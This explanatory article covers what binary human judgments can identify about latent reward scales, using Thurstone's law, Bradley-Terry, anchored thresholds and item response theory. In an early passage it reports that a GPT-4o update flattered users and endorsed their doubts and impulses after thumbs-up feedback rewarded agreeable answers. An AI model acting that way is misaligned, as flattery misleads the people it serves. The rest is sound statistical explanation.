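# What latent scales can binary human judgments support for reward learning?

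## What does a yes/no label say about a continuous reward?

Reward learning is a way of training an AI system when nobody can write down a formula for what the system should do. People judge examples of the system's output, a learning algorithm fits a numerical score, called the reward, to their judgments, and further training pushes the system towards output with a higher reward. The reward is continuous, so one answer may get 1.3 and another 1.7, but the judgments are usually much coarser. A person clicks a thumbs-up or doesn't, or picks one of two answers. The reward therefore depends partly on these judgments and partly on the assumptions the designers made to turn them into numbers.

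### Two kinds of label

A *response* is text that an AI model produces and a *rater* judges. The rater is a person, though in several recent experiments it is another AI model. A *label* is one binary judgment by a rater, and it comes in two kinds.

One kind of binary label is a yes or no about a single response. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta that learned from such labels. Users of Meta's chatbot could attach a heart to a message, and about 0.1% of messages got one. The team collected a million messages, marked each 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't, and trained a model to predict the probability of a heart. A 0 was only a weak no, since it meant just that nobody had pressed the heart. OpenAI similarly used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users as one reward signal among several in an April 2025 update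 to GPT-4o. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had started to flatter people and endorse their doubts and impulses. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's early assessment that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, and that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal.

The other kind of label is a choice between two responses to the same prompt, which is the usual kind in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of reward learning for language models. Developers often discard finer detail even when raters provide it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes early work at Anthropic in which raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale and the researchers reduced it to a binary signal before fitting the reward.

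A yes label means that a response meets some standard, but it doesn't rank two responses that both pass. Choosing between two responses does rank them, but both may be wrong, as Lambert points out. Researchers nevertheless convert one kind of label into the other. *KTO* (2024) presents a method for training on single responses marked desirable or undesirable. The standard academic datasets held choices, so *KTO* counted every winner as desirable and every loser as undesirable in its experiments, an assumption it calls naive.

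RLHF turns labels into behaviour in three steps. Developers first train a language model on example answers so that it follows instructions. They then collect labels and fit a *reward model*, usually a second language model altered to output one number for a prompt and a response. In the last step, the first model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring responses more likely, normally with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. This step uses the reward model's scores in place of raters' judgments. The algorithm tries to raise the *average* reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An average depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on their order.

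### What unlimited labels would fix

Liu and colleagues assume that each response has a *latent quality* as an answer to its prompt. Nobody observes this quality, but labels are noisy evidence about it, and the reward is an estimate of it. In a simple model of yes/no labeling, the rater forms an impression of the response, equal to its latent quality plus some random error, and says yes when the impression exceeds a *threshold*. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses this model for AI judges and raises the concern that one could stretch or shift the latent scale at will.

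If a response has quality 3 and the threshold is 2, adding 10 to both still leaves the response 1 above the threshold, so the probability of a yes doesn't change. Multiplying everything by 5, including the random error, doesn't change the probability either, because the gap and the error grow by the same factor. We therefore couldn't distinguish these versions of the scale with any number of labels.

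Econometricians call this a problem of identification. In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of the term's many uses, Lewbel (2018) describes the test roughly as whether we would know the parameter if we knew the whole population from which the data come. For labels, knowing the population means knowing the exact probability of every label. A feature of the latent scale is *identified* if those probabilities determine it uniquely. Lewbel adds that identification comes before estimation, since no estimator can converge on a value that even complete data would leave undetermined, and that it always requires a model, because data alone never determine the process that generated them.

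We can describe exactly what the labels leave undetermined about the scale by listing the changes to it that do not affect the data. Measurement theorists call such changes *admissible transformations*. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains the term with length, which can be given equally well in inches or centimetres. For labels, a transformation is admissible if it leaves every label probability the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) apply the same idea to rewards in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They characterise each data source by the set of reward transformations that do not change the data, and they note that the ambiguity is harmless when every reward function consistent with the data leads to the same result in use.

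### Order, distance and zero

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone can measure human sensation. Seven years of debate ended in disagreement, mostly about what "measurement" means. In response, the psychologist S. S. Stevens argued in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that measurement comes in several forms. He classified scales by their admissible transformations, which are the ways one can change the numbers and still use them for the same purpose. Three of his types matter for rewards.

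| Scale | Admissible transformations | What keeps its meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any increasing function | order | hardness of minerals |
| Interval | multiply by a positive constant, add any constant | order and ratios of differences | temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | multiply by a positive constant | all of the above and ratios of values | length in metres |

Temperatures of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The step from the second to the third is twice the step from the first to the second on both scales (20 against 10 in Celsius, 36 against 18 in Fahrenheit), so that comparison is a fact about temperature. But 20 is twice 10 while 68 is not twice 50, so whether one temperature is "twice as hot" as another depends on where the scale puts its zero. Length has a real zero, so a two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank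 whether they are measured in metres or inches.

An ordinal scale ranks items but doesn't let us compare the differences between them. The hardness scale for minerals runs from 1 to 10, but the difference in hardness between 9 and 10 need not equal the difference between 2 and 3. Stevens warned that averages of ordinal numbers are wrong to the extent that the steps between them are unequal, though he didn't want to ban the practice, which often gives useful results. His warning also applies to RLHF, where the training algorithm uses averages of the reward. If labels determine only the order of responses, the distances between rewards in those averages come from something other than the labels.

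Label probabilities make a poor measuring scale because they are bounded by 0 and 1. Statisticians often replace a probability *p* with its *log-odds*, or logit, which is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A 50% chance of a yes has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. At 80%, the odds are 4 and the log-odds 1.39; at 95%, they are 19 and 2.94. A 20% chance has log-odds of −1.39, the negative of the value at 80%. Going from 80% to 95% covers half as many percentage points as going from 50% to 80%, but the increase in log-odds is slightly larger (1.56 against 1.39).

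The zero point of such a scale may mean little. Han and colleagues raised the share of messages with hearts from about 0.1% in Meta's data to 10% in their training data, so that the model would see enough of them. This moved the overall log-odds of a heart from −6.9 to −2.2. If the extra hearts were a random draw from all hearts, the log-odds for every message rose by the same 4.7. Differences between messages therefore stay the same, but the zero point depends on how the engineers mixed the data.

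### Two approvals

Suppose a rater with one fixed threshold and no random error reads two summaries of an article, A and B, and says yes to both. Either summary could be much better than the other, and we couldn't tell which from the labels, however many times we repeated the question. If the rater had said yes to A and no to B, we would know that A is better, but not by how much. Applying any increasing function to both the qualities and the threshold would leave the labels unchanged.

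Suppose twenty raters judge both summaries, and sixteen approve of A while eleven approve of B. The distance in quality that this difference implies depends on why the raters disagree. If each rater is perfectly consistent and they differ only in how strict they are, then five of their thresholds lie between B and A, and the distance depends on how closely spaced the thresholds are in that region. If they all share one threshold and judge with random error, the distance depends on how that error is distributed. Or some raters may want detail and others brevity, and there may be no single quality on which A and B differ.

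Suppose that nineteen of the twenty raters approve of a third summary, C, and that the observed shares are the true approval rates. If the raters' thresholds follow the standard logistic distribution, C lies 1.56 above A and A lies 1.19 above B, so the gap between C and A is larger. If the thresholds are spread evenly along the scale, the gaps are proportional to the differences in approvals, which are three between C and A and five between A and B, so the gap between A and B is larger. Both assumptions fit the same labels and give the same order, C, A, B.

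The disagreeing raters told us more than the consistent one, and Skalse and colleagues prove a version of this for choices between two sequences of actions. A chooser who never errs generally reveals only how the sequences rank. One who errs in a particular way, more often when the two sequences are close in value, also reveals how far apart the values are. They stress that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the errors. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone's models of comparison assume one such form, and the Bradley-Terry model behind most reward models assumes another.

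Discussions of reward models often conflate three questions that this example separates. The first is whether the raters share one scale, which they don't if they want different things. The second is identification, or which features of the scale the labels can determine, and collecting more of the same labels doesn't change the answer. The third is how well a finite set of labels estimates those features. More data helps here, and twenty raters are very few. If separate panels of twenty had judged A and B, a rough 95% interval for the difference in approval would run from −3 to +53 percentage points, leaving some doubt about even which summary had the higher approval. With two hundred raters for each summary and the same shares, the interval would shrink to between 16 and 34 points. But if the raters are consistent and differ only in strictness, adding more of them can't show whether their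 thresholds follow the bell shape or the even spread.

There are two main ways to turn labels into a numerical reward. The measurement approach, which comes from psychological testing, explicitly models how latent quality, raters and criteria produce labels. The reward is the latent quality that best explains the labels a response received. The embedding approach, the usual one in RLHF, uses a language model to represent a prompt and response as a vector of numbers, called an *embedding*, and fits a function that turns this vector into a reward that predicts the labels.

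*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) is a current example of the measurement approach. An AI judge, GPT-5.5, gives a yes or no on each criterion in a list written for the prompt, and the method infers the response's quality from the whole pattern of verdicts. It needs new verdicts for every response it scores, whereas an embedding-based reward model, once trained, can score text that no rater has seen.

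## How does disagreement between labels reveal distances?

The approval rates of summaries A, B and C implied different distances depending on why the raters disagreed. In the 1920s Thurstone developed a model based on one precise assumption about such disagreement, to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting. The usual reward models in RLHF use a closely related model.

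### Impressions that vary

Someone who compares the same two handwriting specimens on several occasions won't always prefer the same one. Thurstone concluded in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) that the impression a specimen makes varies around a typical value from one look to the next, and that the person prefers whichever specimen makes the better impression on that occasion. He defined the scale as the spacing of specimens that makes these impressions follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. He added that this definition can be tested, because a spacing that produces a bell curve for one specimen should also produce one for the others.

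The latent quality *r* of an AI model's response is the mean of the impressions it makes, and the *spread* *s* is their standard deviation. The spread is large for an ambiguous response, which seems excellent to people on one occasion and mediocre on another.

The same idea gives a formula for yes/no labels. If we write a rater's impression as *r* + *sZ*, where *Z* is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, it exceeds the threshold *τ* when *Z* is greater than (*τ* − *r*)/*s*. Since the bell curve is symmetrical, the probability is

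P(yes) = Φ((*r* − *τ*)/*s*),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is 0.841, so a response one spread above the threshold gets a yes 84.1% of the time. We can also go in the other direction. If we observe a yes rate of 84.1%, the response must lie one spread above the threshold.

In a comparison, the rater forms two impressions and picks the response with the higher one. If the impressions are independent, their difference follows a normal distribution with mean *r*₁ − *r*₂ and variance *s*₁² + *s*₂². The first response wins when the difference is positive, so

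P(1 beats 2) = Φ((*r*₁ − *r*₂)/√(*s*₁² + *s*₂²)).

Thurstone's full law also allows the two impressions to be correlated. A rater in a generous mood may think better of both specimens, which makes their difference less variable. A fine specimen may make its neighbour look worse, which makes the difference more variable. Thurstone thought it safe to ignore both effects for complicated things like handwriting.

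His law originally described one person who judges the same pair many times. To apply it to many people who each judge once, he had to assume that impressions across the group are also normally distributed. He thought this assumption was safe in practice unless the group "is split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular elements of a specimen. Labels for reward learning usually come from many people who each judge once, so *s* largely describes disagreement between people.

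### Equal spreads and the Bradley-Terry model

Thurstone's simplest version, Case V, gives every item the same spread. If we use that spread as the unit, the distance between two responses is √2 times Φ⁻¹(*p*), where *p* is the share of comparisons that the better one wins and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a position on the bell curve. A response that wins 76% of comparisons is 1 unit better than its rival, and one that wins 92% is 2 units better. So if A beats B 76% of the time and B beats C 76% of the time, then A is 2 units above C and should beat it 92% of the time, which we can check by comparing A and C directly.

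Thurstone ran a check of this kind in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* (1932). He gave 250 pupils at a Chicago high school every pair from a list of 13 nationalities and races and asked which of the two they would rather associate with. Case V put Canadians at 0.97 and Spaniards at −0.35, which implies that 82.5% of pupils should choose Canadians over Spaniards, and 79.9% did. Across all 78 pairs, the average error was 3.6 percentage points. It fell to 2.5 points when he let each group have its own spread. Some improvement was to be expected, since he fitted twelve more numbers to the same 78 proportions and didn't test the result on new data. He also warned that his estimates of the spreads probably had large errors.

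When spreads are unequal, equal win rates can correspond to unequal distances. Makers of educational scales had assumed that differences noticed equally often are equal, but Thurstone gave a counterexample in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927) with three specimens, A, B and C. B's spread is 1.5 times A's, and C's is 1.5 times B's. B lies above A by one of A's spreads, and C lies above B by one of B's. B beats A in 71% of comparisons, and C beats B just as often, but the gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B.

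The Bradley-Terry model has the same structure as Case V but a slightly different noise distribution. It gives

P(1 beats 2) = 1/(1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a win equal the difference in reward. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) recommends this form as useful. You can derive it from Thurstone's model of varying impressions by replacing the normal noise on each impression with noise from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, because the difference between two Gumbel draws follows the logistic distribution. The two models often agree closely. If A beats B 76% of the time and B beats C 76% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats C 91% of the time, while Thurstone's Case V predicts 92%.

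Both models estimate distances from how often one option is preferred to the other, and a dataset with one label per pair doesn't show this rate for any single pair. A reward model can still estimate distances by treating similar pairs as repetitions, but the estimates then depend on which pairs it treats as similar. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz et al., 2025) uses agreement between several raters as one direct but noisy sign of preference strength.

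### The noise supplies the unit

The distances above are all multiples of the noise's spread. *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) writes Thurstone's probability as a function of (*β*₁ − *β*₂)/*σ*, where the *β*s are the qualities and *σ* is the size of the noise. The probability depends only on this ratio, so the paper sets *σ* to 1. Bradley-Terry fixes the scale implicitly by using a logistic curve of fixed width.

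In *A Mental Unit of Measurement* (1927), Thurstone proposed the spread of one standard item as the natural unit for psychological scales. He saw it as an advantage that this unit needs no physical measurement. He stressed that no quality on such a scale is two or three times as strong as another. Stevens later called this kind of scale an interval scale.

Skalse and colleagues show that noisy choices reveal distances, but their result depends on the same convention. Their formula contains a constant, *β*, for how closely a chooser's decisions follow the values of the options, and they assume *β* is known. If it is unknown, the choices determine only the product of *β* and the values. A careful chooser who sees small differences in value could then produce the same data as a careless chooser who sees large ones.

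If we reduce the noise, the distances gradually disappear from the data. When two responses are 1 unit apart and each has a spread of 1, the better one wins 76% of comparisons. With a spread of 0.5 it wins 92%, and with a spread of 0.1 it loses fewer than one comparison in a trillion. A response 10 units ahead would also win practically every time, so we couldn't tell a gap of 1 from a gap of 10, and with no noise at all the labels would show only the order of the responses.

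Near-unanimous labels are poor evidence about distance. Thurstone recommended giving less weight to a 99% win rate than to a 55% one, because the same error in the percentage produces a larger error in the estimated distance at 99%. With 100 labels for each pair and a standard deviation of 1 for each item, the standard error of the estimated distance is about 0.18 at 55% and 0.53 at 99%. If all 100 labels agree, the best-fitting distance is infinite.

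The unit also changes with the amount of noise. Suppose raters form similar impressions of answers to a factual question (a spread of 0.5) but very different impressions of poems (a spread of 2). In each case one response is better than the other by 1 unit. The better factual answer wins 92% of comparisons and the better poem wins 64%. A model that assumes a spread of 1 everywhere will put the factual answers 2 units apart and the poems 0.5 units apart. Its reward differences are differences in quality divided by the spread, which can affect how much each prompt counts in training.

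### What comparisons leave free

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study reward models that estimate a mean and a spread for each response, hoping to distinguish a mediocre response from a controversial one. Bradley-Terry can represent disagreement only by moving two rewards closer together, but a model with spreads can also represent it by widening the spreads while keeping the means apart.

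They first prove that comparisons can't uniquely determine both the means and the spreads. As with yes/no labels, we can shift or stretch the scale without changing any probability. Here, we shift it by adding a constant *b* to every mean and stretch it by multiplying every mean and spread by a positive constant *c*.

Fang and colleagues state this result with one *b* and one *c* for the whole dataset, but in the usual RLHF data both can differ between prompts. Raters compare responses to the same prompt, as the survey by Liu and colleagues explains, so no label connects the responses to one prompt with the responses to another. Assuming equal noise everywhere, as Bradley-Terry does, fixes *c* but still leaves a separate *b* for each prompt. If a reward model gives 1.7 to a response to one prompt and 1.3 to a response to another, that doesn't mean raters would consider the first response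 better, because something other than the comparisons determined the relative level of the two rewards.

The spreads of individual responses are even harder to recover. By Thurstone's count, *n* items have 2*n* unknown means and spreads, or 2*n* − 2 after we choose a zero point and a unit. Each of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs supplies one equation. Two responses give one equation for two unknowns, three give three equations for four unknowns, and four are the fewest that give as many equations as unknowns (six of each). Many preference datasets have just two responses for each prompt, so a model can estimate separate spreads only if we assume that similar responses have similar spreads.

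Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a solution either. If all the responses have the same mean, each wins half its comparisons whatever the spreads are. Thurstone also noted that if impressions are correlated and every pair can have its own correlation, each new equation adds an unknown. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that for normal impressions of three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of means, spreads and correlations give the same pairwise probabilities, even after one fixes the zero point and the unit. The paper also proves that asking people to pick the best of three responses would identify the combination.

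### Two fixed thresholds

Fang and colleagues solve this by adding yes/no labels about single responses, using two thresholds, called *anchors*, that stay the same for all prompts. One could be the level at which a response counts as acceptable and the other the level at which it counts as good.

Let the thresholds be *τ*₁ and *τ*₂, with *τ*₁ the lower one. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the two yes rates of a response gives two numbers:

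*z*₁ = (*r* − *τ*₁)/*s* and *z*₂ = (*r* − *τ*₂)/*s*.

Subtracting the second from the first removes *r* and leaves (*τ*₂ − *τ*₁)/*s*. It follows that

*s* = (*τ*₂ − *τ*₁)/(*z*₁ − *z*₂) and *r* = *τ*₁ + *s* *z*₁.

So the two rates determine both the mean and the spread. This works for each response separately, without comparisons. Because all prompts share the same thresholds, it also removes the separate shift and unit for each prompt. The thresholds fix the scale as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. We choose their values by convention, and everything else then has a definite position.

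Here is an example with thresholds at 0 and 1.

| Response | Yes rate at 0 | Yes rate at 1 | *z*₁ | *z*₂ | Spread *s* | Mean *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.841 | 0.500 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.691 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The two responses have the same mean quality, but raters disagree more about B. At the upper threshold, both get a yes half the time. At the lower threshold, B looks worse because its wider spread puts more of the impressions below 0. At a very strict threshold of 3, B would look better, with a yes from 16% of raters compared with only 2% for A. So when spreads differ, the yes rates at a single threshold may not rank responses by their means. Comparisons do rank them by their means under Thurstone's model with independent impressions, because the response with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. A and B would each win half their comparisons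 with each other.

The spread can be hard to estimate even when it is identified. If separate groups of 100 raters judged B at each threshold and gave exactly these rates, a rough 95% interval for its spread would run from 1.2 to 7. The corresponding interval for A would be 0.7 to 1.6, so we couldn't be sure that the spreads differ. Fang and colleagues note that the position of the thresholds also matters. Thresholds that are too close together give almost the same yes rate, so the second adds little, and when thresholds are too extreme, nearly every response passes or nearly every response fails.

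### Training with thresholds

To turn this into a training method, Fang and colleagues start from one of Meta's Llama language models, which converts a prompt and response into an embedding. One linear function computes the mean from this embedding. Another computes the variance, with an added step that keeps the result positive. Training minimises the sum of two penalties. The first penalises assigning low probability to the raters' choices, where a 3–1 split among four raters counts as 75% instead of as a simple win. The second, which has a weight of 0.1, penalises assigning low probability to the threshold labels, which place each response below both thresholds, between them or above both.

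The study used four datasets. In MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, people compared the responses. In PersonalLLM, the preferences came from ten reward models, so the disagreement is between AI systems. The study counted a tie as half a vote for each side and discarded pairs that split evenly, although an even split is good evidence that two responses are equally good.

Preference datasets rarely include threshold labels, so the team generated them all from the scores of three models, without human labelers. One was Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model. The other two were AI judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which rated each response from 1 to 10 on six criteria, and the team took a weighted average of those ratings. For each model, the team placed the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores in the training data.

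The table shows the accuracy of the smallest reward models, with about a billion parameters, on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The "majority labels" model was trained only on which response won the vote. "No thresholds" is the model with means and spreads trained on comparisons alone.

| Training data | Bradley-Terry | Bradley-Terry, majority labels | No thresholds | Skywork thresholds | DeepSeek-Pro thresholds | DeepSeek-Flash thresholds |
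|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 58.6% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% | 72.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 64.8% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 68.6% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 70.3% |

Models with thresholds beat ordinary Bradley-Terry models in eleven of the twelve cases, but many gains were small. With 3-billion-parameter models, Skywork thresholds raised accuracy on MultiPref from 71.7% to 82.1%, and DeepSeek-Flash thresholds raised it on HelpSteer3 from 79.4% to 83.8%. With 8-billion-parameter models trained on HelpSteer2, Bradley-Terry reached 87.1%, and the versions with thresholds reached 87.6% to 88.8%. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the smallest models with thresholds all scored within 1.3 points of Bradley-Terry.

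The team also used the 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on MultiPref to improve a language model's output. In one test, the language model wrote up to 64 responses to each of 500 prompts, and the team used the reward model to pick the best. In another, they trained the language model to increase the reward. They scored the results with a separate, larger reward model, UltraRM-13b. The reward models with thresholds did best at picking responses. Their results also didn't decline during training, while those of the majority-label model and the model without thresholds soon got worse. Picking responses by a cautious score, which subtracts a multiple of the spread from the mean, improved the results further.

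It isn't clear that these gains come from fixing the zero point and unit. Accuracy on pairs and the choice of the best response depend only on how the rewards for a single prompt are ordered, so shifting all of those rewards, or rescaling their means and spreads together, changes neither. The thresholds may have helped by determining the spreads of individual responses, which pairs leave open even after one chooses a zero point and a unit, or simply by transferring information from the AI judges. Skywork's model scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself, far more than the models that learned from its thresholds, and the models without thresholds received no information from it. Copying doesn't fully explain the gains, though, since the best HelpSteer3 model scored 83.8%, compared with 81.7% for DeepSeek-Flash, the source of its thresholds. A Bradley-Terry model trained with the same AI scores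 would have been a fairer comparison.

Fang and colleagues found better evidence that thresholds recover the scale in a simulation where they knew the true means and spreads. The model with thresholds recovered both. It also outperformed the model without thresholds on the reported measures when the researchers corrupted up to 40% of the threshold labels.

### Whose scale the thresholds carry

In the simulation, the team drew an impression at random from each response's own distribution and compared it with both thresholds, as the theorem requires. The real experiments used one score per response instead. Skywork's model gives a fixed score, and the team ran the DeepSeek judges at temperature 0, which is meant to remove random variation. A response therefore either passed a threshold or didn't, so its yes rate was 1 or 0. The formulas for *r* and *s* don't work with these rates, because Φ⁻¹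 is infinite at 0 and 1.

The model could still learn intermediate probabilities by pooling responses with similar embeddings, some of which passed and some of which failed. But the spread then reflects both how much the raters disagreed in the comparisons and how poorly the embedding predicts the AI judge's score, so a response could get a large spread even if people agree about it.

The theorem also assumes that the same impressions produce both kinds of label. In the three datasets with human comparisons, this means that people and the AI judge must assess the same latent quality. If they don't, training produces a compromise. Human choices and the judge both influence the order and distances within a prompt, but the judge largely determines how responses to different prompts compare. If the judge consistently gives poems lower marks than factual answers, the reward will reflect that difference,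 even if the people who made the comparisons would disagree.

With the DeepSeek judges, the scale also depends on weights that the researchers chose. Following instructions and factual correctness each count for 25% of the score, completeness for 20%, and clarity, conciseness and safety for 10% each. Doubling the weight on safety would move some responses across a threshold without any change in the human labels. Skywork has a more basic problem because its model is itself a reward model trained on comparisons. Those comparisons also do not determine the relative level of different prompts, so its thresholds may pass on a relation between prompts that no rater judged.

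Using percentiles also ties the scale to a particular collection of responses. A quarter of the training responses fall below the lower threshold, however good they are. If another team applied the method to better responses, both thresholds would represent higher quality, so the same reward would mean something different in the two models.

People could provide the threshold labels instead. Several raters would need to judge whether each response, or group of similar responses, is acceptable and whether it is good, using the same two standards for every prompt. Questionnaires and exams work similarly, with many criteria of different difficulty that each act as a threshold.

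## What do item response models recover from many yes/no labels?

Examiners have long turned many right and wrong answers into one number for each person, and the statistical models they use for this belong to *item response theory*. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, review its uses in exams, in international school surveys such as PISA and in questionnaires about health and personality. We can apply the theory to reward learning by renaming its parts. The examinee becomes the response being judged, and ability becomes latent quality. A test item becomes a *criterion*, such as whether a medical answer mentions side effects, and a correct answer becomes a yes label. (The "response" in the theory's name is the examinee's answer, so it corresponds to a label and not to the text being judged.)

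### Three response curves

The simplest model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives each response a quality *θ* and each criterion a difficulty *b*:

P(yes) = 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*)).

The log-odds of a yes are *θ* − *b*, so this is the Bradley-Terry model with a criterion in place of one of the responses. A response of quality 1 has a 73% chance of a yes on a criterion of difficulty 0, and a 27% chance on a criterion of difficulty 2.

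Rasch's model assumes that the log-odds of a yes rise equally steeply with quality for every criterion. The two-parameter model gives each criterion its own discrimination *a*:

P(yes) = F(*a*(*θ* − *b*)).

Here F is either the logistic curve, as in Rasch's model, or the normal curve Φ. Thurstone's formula for yes/no labels has the same form, with the threshold as *b* and one divided by the spread as *a*. Suppose quality rises from half a unit below a criterion's difficulty to half a unit above it. With the logistic curve, the chance of a yes rises from 18% to 82% if the discrimination is 3, but only from 44% to 56% if it is 0.5.

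Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, gave evidence that exam items differ in this way. In data from 3,805 examinees on five tests, the correlations between single items and the total score varied at least five times as much as sampling error would explain.

The three-parameter model adds a floor *c*, because even weak students get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing:

P(yes) = *c* + (1 − *c*)F(*a*(*θ* − *b*)).

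For labels, the floor represents yeses that raters give regardless of quality. If 30% of labels on a criterion come from people who approve of everything, even a terrible response gets a yes 30% of the time.

All three models also assume *local independence*, which means that once we know a response's quality, its label on one criterion doesn't help us predict its label on another. Two criteria with nearly the same meaning violate this assumption.

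### Shifting and stretching

The two-parameter model leaves the zero point and the unit of the scale free, just as Thurstone's model does. If we replace every *θ* by *uθ* + *v* and every *b* by *ub* + *v*, the gap between quality and difficulty grows by the factor *u*. Dividing every *a* by *u* cancels this:

(*a*/*u*)((*uθ* + *v*) − (*ub* + *v*)) = *a*(*θ* − *b*).

Every label probability stays the same. Van der Linden and Barrett (2015), in *Linking Item Response Model Parameters*, derive these rules for converting one set of estimates into another. The rules leave the floor *c* unchanged. In Rasch's model we can only shift the scale, because setting every discrimination to 1 already fixes its unit.

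Any two suitable conventions fix the latent scale's zero point and unit. Chen and colleagues describe the usual choice, which gives the latent trait a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. *Computational strategies and estimation performance with Bayesian semiparametric Item Response Theory models* (Paganin, Paciorek and colleagues, 2021) lists two others: making the difficulties sum to zero and the discriminations multiply to one, or fixing the values of two individuals, as political scientists often do. For reward learning, the last option would mean setting one reference response to 0 and another to 1.

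The choice affects comparisons between analyses, but not comparisons within one. Van der Linden and Barrett point out that applying the same convention to different groups generally produces different scales. If developers set the average quality to 0 at the start of training and again at the end, the average reward would be 0 both times, however much the model had improved.

Shared criteria can connect the two scales if they work the same way on both occasions. If two criteria have difficulties of 0 and 1 on the old scale and −1.5 and −1 on the new one, doubling a new value and adding 3 gives the old value. A response of quality 0 at the end of training would have quality 3 on the old scale.

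### Raters who approve by default

Adding a floor can create a more serious problem than a free zero point. Maris and Bechger (2009), in *On interpreting the model parameters for the three parameter logistic model*, showed that if all criteria have the same discrimination, changes in quality and difficulty can compensate for changes in the floors. If every discrimination is 1, we can add a constant *ℓ* to every e^*θ*, subtract it from every e^*b* and change each floor to (*c*e^*b* − *ℓ*)/(e^*b* − *ℓ*). The label probabilities stay the same, as long as the new floors and e^*θ* values stay in their allowed ranges.

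For example, two analysts might model yes/no labels for three responses on two criteria. One thinks some raters approve by default, with a floor of 50% on the first criterion and 25% on the second, and puts the difficulties at 0.69 and 1.39. The other thinks no raters approve by default and puts the difficulties at 0 and 1.10.

| Response | Yes rate, first criterion | Yes rate, second criterion | Quality if there are floors | Quality if there are none |
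|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 53% | 27% | −2 | 0.13 |
| Middling | 67% | 40% | 0 | 0.69 |
| Strong | 89% | 74% | 2 | 2.13 |

Both analysts predict exactly these yes rates, so even unlimited labels of this kind couldn't show which of them is right. They agree on the order of the responses but not on the distances between them. The two gaps are equal with floors, but the upper gap is 2.5 times the lower one without them. The labels therefore don't determine even the ratios of differences, which an interval scale requires.

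Maris and Bechger describe two psychometricians who analyse a test with surprisingly few very low scores. One concludes that the weakest students never took the test, the other that students guess, and both models fit the data perfectly. Similarly, if few responses get very low scores from raters, the worst responses may never have reached them, or some raters may say yes to anything. Maris and Bechger suggest letting students say that they don't know the answer. Raters could likewise be allowed to give no judgment, which would help if those who now approve by default used that option.

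Another solution is to find one criterion on which nobody approves by default. San Martín, Rolin and Castro (2013), in *Identification of the 1PL Model with Guessing Parameter*, proved that when discriminations equal 1, fixing one item's difficulty and floor at zero identifies everything else, as long as examinees differ in ability. The fixed difficulty sets the zero point, and the fixed floor rules out the compensating changes. A response's quality is then the log-odds of a yes on that criterion.

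Their result treats the quality of each response as a separate unknown number (*fixed effects*) and assumes we know the exact probability of a yes for each response on each criterion. If we instead treat the responses as random draws from a population, a finite set of criteria doesn't determine the full distribution of quality in that population, even with the same two restrictions. Labeling more responses on the same criteria wouldn't help. The proof that the distribution becomes identified requires infinitely many criteria.

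Psychometricians took longer to settle the case in which discriminations differ. San Martín, González and Tuerlinckx (2015), in *On the Unidentifiability of the Fixed-Effects 3PL Model*, argued that the three-parameter model isn't identified either. Their erratum restated the theorem to say that, even with the first item's discrimination fixed at 1 and its difficulty and floor fixed at 0, the data identify the examinees' abilities but not the other items' parameters.

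Wu corrected this conclusion in 2016, according to Noventa, Ye and colleagues (2024) in *On the Identifiability of 3- and 4-Parameter Item Response Theory Models*. With at least four people of different ability and two items of different discrimination, the model is identified apart from the usual shift and stretch of the scale. In the simplest case, a first criterion has already fixed the quality of every response. Any other criterion then has three unknown numbers, and each response gives one point on its curve. Two different curves of this kind cross at most twice, so three responses of different quality determine the curve.

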